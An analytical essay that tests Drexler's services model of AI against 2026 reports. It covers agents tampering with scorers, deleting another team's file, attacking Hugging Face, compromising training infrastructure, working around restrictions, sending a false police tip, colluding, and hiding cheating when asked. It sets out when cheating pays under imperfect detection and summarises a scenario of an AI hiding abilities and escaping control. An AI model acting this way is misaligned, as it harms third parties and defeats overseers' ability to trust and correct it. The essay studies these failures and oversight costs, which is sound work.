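Cheating is easier to count than reward-seeking. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

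*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests using scenarios from 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

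Training is the most likely reason some models cheat more than others. Badly written tasks can help explain why agents cheat at all, but every model faced the same scenarios, so they can't explain the differences between models. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. In August, OpenAI said it was improving the models that assign rewards so that they detect unsafe behaviour better, and training its models to be more honest about what they had done. As recently as June, METR had recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its harnesses, than for any other public model. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but OpenAI seems to have reduced cheating quickly. Google's newer model also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company with one model that cheats often can still produce another that cheats much less.

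The small differences at the top could easily be luck. If the 25 scenarios are the variants that Gray Swan repeated, each model had 125 runs, so Astra's 0.8% would be one run and Fable's 4.1% about five.

A low rate could also mean that a model recognises that it is being tested. A reward-seeker that expects somebody to check for cheating has good reason not to cheat, and would do well on this benchmark for the same reason that o3 kept its promise. Models did worse in the tests of July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

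### Agents that acted on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working through a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 700 agents took part, that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the benchmark's automated scorer, and that some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

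The evidence about motive comes from the attack on Hugging Face, because METR's investigation did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which led to the July 20 shutdown.

These agents had a bounded task with a score at the end, yet they adopted an unbounded subgoal. Drexler recalled a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could be served by turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answered that bounded tasks give a system no reason to pursue such long-range subgoals, which would only waste resources. In July the subgoal did look useful for the task, and whatever resources it took were evidently too few to deter the agents.

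The compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure closely fits one of his warnings. In section 18.9 of his report, he writes that the distinctions between developer, training system and agent offer ways to keep control, "yet levels can be collapsed", and that having the means of control does not rule out accidents or abuse. An agent that compromises the infrastructure used to train it has crossed from one of those levels into another.

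Drexler also warned, in sections 11.7 and 14.8 of his report, that some combinations of stable, well-optimised components could behave in unexpected and problematic ways. He thought developers could mostly avoid collusion by using many systems with different histories, roles and information. His list of conditions that make collusion easier includes "shared histories and objectives", and OpenAI's agents had both, since they came from the same developer and worked on the same benchmark. Developers lose the diversity he relied on as a safeguard when they use copies of a few general models.

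Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. The police marked it as spam, and Fortune reported in October that they called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

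These actions happened during evaluations and internal use, when the models were supposedly still inside the laboratory. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes another such case, a British safety test in which agents based on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5 and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

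### Narrow focus or a general habit

One reading of all this cheating is that the agents focused narrowly on badly specified tasks, and that the developers forgot to penalize side effects. The agent that deleted another team's file was following an instruction to free up space. Claude worked around restrictions because they kept it from finishing its assignment. Nobody has reported that any of these agents had an aim outside its task, which is consistent with what Drexler expected.

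Or it may be a general habit of seeking reward that agents carry from one task to the next. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. If the models had learned only that trick, which the documents never mentioned, the training should not have made their choice between two styles of code depend more on the grader's supposed taste. But on short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

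The two models also differed. Before seeing these numbers, Redwood's staff had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more than Kimi had. The same kind of training can therefore produce a strong general habit in one model and a weak one in another, so we shouldn't assume that every agent that cheats has the habit.

The second reading fits o3 and Redwood's models better. The incidents are harder to classify, because an agent seeking a high score and an agent too intent on its task would do many of the same things. The agents that risked their own results in July to help others fit neither reading neatly, since neither concentrating on their own task nor seeking their own reward would have led them to do it.

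Even the first reading supports Drexler's prediction less than it seems to. He predicted narrow behaviour as well as narrow aims, and an agent that attacks another company for the sake of a test score has a narrow aim but is not behaving narrowly.

Developers can try to restore his conditions by charging for side effects. In the formula *V* − *aR* − *bU*, that means raising *b*, and the low rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that it helps. But a grader can charge only for what it detects. If cheating gains an agent *G* points and costs *P* points when the grader catches it, which happens with probability *c*, cheating raises the expected score whenever

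*G* > *cP*

If the penalty for cheating is five times the gain, cheating still has a positive expected reward when the chance of being caught is below 20%. A reward-seeker would therefore cheat below that threshold, while an agent that has learned to do its task honestly would not. Harder training against cheating could therefore make agents behave much better under observation while changing their behaviour less when they are unlikely to be caught. Højmark and colleagues expect alignment training to generalise worse as models get better at recognising when a grader is present.

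### What oversight cost

OpenAI's response to the July incidents is the best evidence so far on whether oversight slows research. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones, and that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

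Part of the two-week pause was for catching up on oversight. OpenAI had already been monitoring the runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It might have avoided the pause if it had built stronger barriers from the start, so a defender of the services account can fairly blame the pause on neglected oversight. The resources that monitoring continues to require are a better test of that account.

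OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

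Most of this design matches Drexler's ideas. He expected AI systems to help people monitor other AI systems, and he thought trained detectors could identify the kind of information an opaque network contained. The monitors are outside the research loop, as he recommended, so a run continues unless something sets off an alarm.

Monitors still slow research down because they run on the same scarce chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory that monitors all its inference this way can do 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the work it did before. Drexler asked whether the research loop would have to wait for people, but he did not consider that the loop and its monitors might need the same chips.

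The computing then "moved rather than stopped", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* put it, which is more favourable to him. The restrictions on Astra took effect on August 7, after the pause had ended. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

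If a 17.2% rise in the other models' computing offset 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as much computing as Astra. Astra's share of the total then fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. In the July shutdown, by contrast, computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply, because the shutdown affected the service that training runs relied on and there was no unrestricted model to move to.

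OpenAI lost very little computing from restricting one model, but a lot from restricting the shared infrastructure. The first case supports Drexler's prediction, because the separation between versions limited the loss. But training an older model is not the same research as training the newest one. OpenAI describes the change as substitution, and reports that researchers found other uses for the computing they could no longer use on Astra, some of which were presumably second choices. The delay to Astra was not long, since Gray Swan was testing a released version by mid-November.

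Oversight is therefore a real but moderate burden, and developers under competitive pressure might well accept it. Drexler expected the burden to be small because basic research doesn't affect the world directly, but two incidents in July count against that reason. Agents still in testing attacked another company, and a model being evaluated or used internally sent a false tip to the police. Once research agents can use tools and reach a network, their research needs the careful handling that Drexler reserved for applications.

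## How the framework's author and critics judge the predictions

Drexler and his critics have been judging the services account since 2019, but for most of that time they could not draw on the measurements and incidents of 2026. Their verdicts are weaker evidence than an experiment, because each judge chose which claims to count and several were defending their own positions. But most gave reasons, which we can compare with what happened later.

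### Objections from 2019

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a widely discussed summary of Drexler's report and added his own objections, including one about learning. Drexler had separated learning from competence, because developers can train a system and then use what it has learned without the system changing further. Shah replied that people who worried about AI agents mostly had in mind systems that learn or plan while they work, and that even a fully trained system might do this if it had an external memory.

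That nearly describes today's research agents. Their parameters stay fixed during a job, but they can still learn a great deal that wasn't in their training. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they gathered information about a benchmark's scorer. Fixed parameters therefore don't guarantee fixed behaviour, which makes Drexler's separation less reassuring than it looked. Shah returned to the point two years after his summary, writing that an AI system wouldn't have to practise taking over the world and fail, because it could read the relevant textbooks until its plan seemed likely to work.

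Shah also doubted that specialised services would stay competitive. He thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training, in which one system learns to go from raw input to finished result, works better than a structure of separate parts. He expected services to come first, since structured systems need less computing, and a single general agent to outperform them later. Drexler replied by email that nobody can train a broad set of tasks end to end, because the tasks start from different inputs and produce different results. He saw little to gain from joining organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning, which have few direct links. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, though he admitted he didn't know how to argue for that.

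The success of foundation models supports Shah's view, since a single model trained on text about every subject turns out to be good at many separate jobs. By 2021 he had made his claim more precise. He thought that for each task, an integrated system outperforms a structured one above some amount of data, model capacity and computing, and that this amount rises with the difficulty of the task. Structured systems would therefore do the hardest tasks at any given time, and integrated ones would take those over while people found harder ones. Automated machine learning has followed roughly this course. GPT-4o did best at Kaggle competitions when programmers specified the procedure, and later models became good enough to choose their own steps.

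Wei Dai, who had read the report in draft, asked Shah why somebody wouldn't simply connect a few services to make a general agent. Drexler had written that such an agent would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah proposed a pair of services to show what bounded parts could do: a planner that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and an executor that carries out its next step. He first said the pair would have none of the dangerous intermediate goals Bostrom described. Dai asked what would stop the planner from writing a plan to cure cancer that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might object. Shah conceded the point. He still felt the danger would be easier to deal with in a plan than inside an agent, but he couldn't fully explain why.

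Developers have since done roughly what Dai described. The harness is a simple loop, and once capable models existed, connecting them to tools took no conceptual breakthrough. Shah's intuition also has some support, since OpenAI monitors agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Dai had warned that somebody in a hurry might have the planner write only for machines, which would remove that advantage.

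Richard Ngo's main objection, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used his own post as an example, since writing it required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand a high-level idea and pass it to another that wrote essays. Later experiments with teams of agents support his objection for work whose steps depend closely on one another, but not for work that can be split into independent parts.

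Ngo accepted modules but objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each one does and how it passes on its work, because he expected systems that learn their own internal structure to outcompete those designed this way. He wrote that if a module with no known task counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain. This is still a good reply to anyone who treats every internal division of labour as a success for the services account.

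He also foresaw an overseer service that would allocate work to the other services. He doubted that developers could keep it bounded, because it would need to understand the world broadly and take on jobs of almost unlimited length. A coding agent that starts subagents is a small overseer, and OpenAI hopes for models that can work indefinitely, which implies a larger one.

Ngo was less accurate about how general systems would arise. He leaned towards reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, whereas today's models got most of their knowledge from text. His forecast that people would be removed from decision-making remains untested. He expected pressure to remove them when, for instance, a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, but agents are still worse than people at setting research priorities. He concluded that the services account might be a good model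 of the early steps towards general AI but a worse one of the later period, and that it was more valuable as a research agenda than as a set of predictions.

### Drexler's revisions in 2023

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023, after GPT-4's release. He judged that the abstract model fitted reality "quite well", and most of his comments confirm what he had written. The exceptions are more informative because he had no reason to exaggerate them.

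He wrote that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", but language models showed that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2019 he had also argued that putting many abilities into one agent would hide their complexity without reducing it. He now accepted that language models weakened this argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

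This surprise led him to a new principle, "Generality facilitates specialization." Developers can fit a general model to a task with further training or just a prompt. That is true, but it changes what "specialised" means. In 2019 the word meant distinct systems for distinct tasks, but from 2023 it could mean one system with different instructions. The revision makes the services account a better description of AI, but it doesn't make the original forecast more accurate.

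Drexler revised his view of reward much less. He still described reward as a mechanism for adjusting parameters, and added that language models don't look for easier text to earn more reward. The later versions of o3, which increasingly sided with their grader, fit this view poorly. But they were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a method developers had hardly begun to apply to language models in 2023.

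He thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that somebody would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. He knew of "no persuasive argument" for powerful unitary agents, and attributed their appeal to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. This still seems a reasonable explanation of why anyone would want an agent with its own aims, but it doesn't explain the general agents that take assignments, which developers adopted because they were cheap to adapt and customers paid for them.

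He also made a new forecast that the best general language systems would very likely use multiple models, even for language-centred tasks. He was partly right, since some research systems combine several models, but these are general models that differ mainly in strength and price.

### Foundation models and the question of unity

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who agreed with much of the services account, argued in 2023 that its neglect of foundation models had left readers with the wrong picture. In that picture, which he said Drexler may not have intended, developers train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and automation spreads through the economy like a wave. Barnett pointed out that sharing one expensive model among many tasks costs far less.

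If nearly all the money goes into the shared model, developers can automate very little until they have it and a great deal soon afterwards. Barnett guessed that training compute would have to grow by five to ten orders of magnitude to get from models that could do a few valuable tasks to models that could do almost everything. At OpenAI, agents took on more work in every category of research within eight months, which looks more like the sudden change Barnett described than like automation spreading from task to task.

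Barnett also expected few companies to survive at the frontier, since a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have almost no market. Most AI systems would be built on a few foundation models, so a fault in one model could reappear in every system built on it.

Barnett still credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter disputed even that, arguing that copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories and no rival factions, and that anyone who believed the 2019 report would have expected something far more modular. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had done better in a 2017 Facebook comment.

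Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory training a research AI, perhaps to obey orders safely, using neural networks whose preferences nobody can read. The staff patch each false alarm and each real case of misbehaviour until the system understands people well enough to predict what its trainers will reward. The staff mistake this for good behaviour. Someone suggests slowing down, but someone else points out that China and Russia have stolen the code. The AI conceals some of its new abilities, builds another system that improves itself more freely, and remakes everything within reach to suit a goal that nobody intended.

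Barnett replied that people already expected opaque networks in 2017. He thought self-improvement would come from AI helping researchers, with people gradually becoming unnecessary, not from a network modifying parts of itself during training. He saw no significant evidence of a plotting agent inside a model, and he doubted that models would hide their abilities while training rewarded impressive results. He added that GPT-4 was "just a bounded service" and that its copies weren't coordinating to achieve anything.

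Later evidence supports parts of both views. Models have learned what their graders reward, developers have patched one kind of misbehaviour after another, and OpenAI's chief scientist defends the company's pace by citing the need to stay at the frontier. These developments resemble Yudkowsky's sketch, but it describes a long sequence of events, so it is easy to pick out the ones that happened. Laboratories still improve their models in separate versions that people test, as Barnett and Drexler expected, rather than through a system that frees itself to modify its own workings.

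Whether copies of a model amount to one agent is harder to settle. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each run a million copies of their few smartest systems, "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view, because some agents risked failing their own task to help the group. Drexler wrote in 2023 that developers can make models differ through training and prompts, and can leave out persistent memory and communication between them. The agents in the July attack were working on the same benchmark, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how copies would behave if a developer set them to check one another.

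### Drexler's later claims

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler contrasts the old idea of a machine that improves itself with the process he sees happening, in which many tools make research easier. One of his examples is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, researchers need to know how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. They once worked out the formulas by hand for each family of models. Programs such as Theano automated this, and many more people could build neural networks. Some of the research that became practical then produced better tools.

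Drexler's account of the mechanism agrees with most of the evidence, since people still connect the stages of research and decide which results to use. There is less support for his description of the tools as specialised and their progress as gradual, "not sudden systemic leaps". One of his examples is software that generates kernels for AI chips, a task for which OpenAI now uses a general model. He acknowledges that language models have brought "a more integrated kind of generality" to roles once held by people, but maintains that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", because coordinating tools is itself a task. If so, his account fits a laboratory that uses many specialised tools as well as it fits one that runs on a single general model.

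He goes further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 essays he wrote over two years. He writes that compound systems, which combine several components, have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks instead of giving AI goals of its own. He says that his framework "anticipated this direction", but also that the work "is not an exercise in prediction", and that predictions are for spectators while participants weigh options. If he isn't predicting, and so can't be blamed when events go another way, he shouldn't take credit when they match his framework.

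Drexler included task-focused agents in his framework before they became popular. In a 2018 talk, he said that "agents are not central, they are products", and useful ones of many kinds. The part of the claim about compound systems is more doubtful. His evidence for their rise is a Berkeley article from February 2024, about when his series of essays began. Only his 2019 report could have anticipated them by much, and in it he expected the components to be specialised.

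Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade and admires it, defends Drexler's refusal to forecast. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, he explains that Drexler wants readers to see what they could build before they choose, and offers neither "a straight prediction" of how people will build AI nor quite a prescription. He adds that people who dismiss the ideas have almost always misread them as some simpler claim. This defence is fair for the recent essays but weaker for the 2019 account, which Drexler presented partly as a description of how people develop AI.

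Cotton-Barratt also lists questions that Drexler says little about. One is when people would still want agents if they already had plenty of powerful systems that weren't agents. Anyone forecasting automated research needed to answer this. Developers turned out to want agents for jobs whose steps they couldn't plan in advance, and for jobs where too much is lost when one system hands over to another. Drexler's argument that research consists of loosely coupled tasks suggested that research wouldn't be such a job. Cotton-Barratt adds that Drexler says little about the trend towards models so large that only a few companies can compete, which Barnett had also noticed.

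### A rival forecast with dates

Some of Drexler's rivals have made specific predictions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development. They said they aimed for accuracy, and they made the scenario concrete so that people could judge years later who had been right. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

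In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then research. General agents do this work, and each generation helps create the next. In the scenario's timeline, AI research goes 4 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times with a superintelligent one. Drexler's services account has no dates or multipliers, and he declined to say in what order the tasks would be automated.

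The two forecasts also differ on what training does. In *AI 2027*, training agents to complete tasks gives them "drives", such as understanding the task clearly, because agents that do so succeed more often. They may also develop a drive to present their results in the best light. Later in the story, OpenBrain's AI turns against its developers. Drexler expected training to remove whatever a task didn't need. Most models in the UK's tests cheated and then didn't admit it, which fits *AI 2027* better. But its authors had a large advantage over Drexler because they were writing in 2025 and could observe trained language models.

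The AI 2027 forecast has been wrong in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, later used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

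They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the new estimate of the speed-up.

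The update depends heavily on METR's figure for Anthropic's overall acceleration, which METR thought could be as low as 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the low figure implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.24 (1 + 0.8 × 0.3). Still, Lifland and colleagues were able to discover within three months that their model was wrong because they had given it numbers that could be checked. The services account can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict how fast automation would go.

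A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't by itself refute him either. The definition doesn't specify the kind of system or who sets its aims, so a large set of services under human direction could satisfy it. The scenario contradicts the services account in its claims about general agents and the drives they acquire, and the date a superhuman AI researcher arrives won't show whether those claims are true.

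### A fair way to score the forecasts

The judges disagree partly because they count different things as success. A fair rule would credit a forecast only where its rivals predicted something else, judge it by its original wording, and compare it only with forecasts made with about the same knowledge. *AI 2027* is a reasonable rival for events after April 2025, but it should get no credit over Drexler's forecast for taking foundation models into account.

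The rule becomes arithmetic if each side divides 100% among the possible outcomes in advance. The credit for a forecast is then

P(outcome | forecast) / P(outcome | rival)

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the forecast, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. Yudkowsky's prediction of opaque neural networks has a ratio of roughly 1, because Drexler expected them too. Someone who widens a claim after the event adds together the probabilities of several outcomes when only one of them happened.

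Drexler's claim that compound systems match his framework is a good test. The percentages below are invented, but they reflect what each side emphasized in writing.

| How AI research divides among systems | Services account in 2019 | Unified-agent view |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate specialist systems | 70% | 25% |
| A few general models in many roles | 20% | 25% |
| One system with no lasting division of roles | 10% | 50% |

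The laboratories used a few general models in many roles. The ratio for that outcome is 20/25, or 0.8, a slight loss for Drexler. But if any system with several components counts as a match, he can add the specialist systems to his total and claim 90/50, or 1.8, which turns the loss into a gain on the same evidence.

Someone defending Drexler's prediction on the loose reading, which counts one model in several roles as several components, could object that 20% is too low. If general models in many roles deserved 40% in 2019, and separate specialists 50%, the ratio would be 1.6 and widening the claim would hardly matter. But Drexler's comments from 2023 support the lower figure, because he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems.
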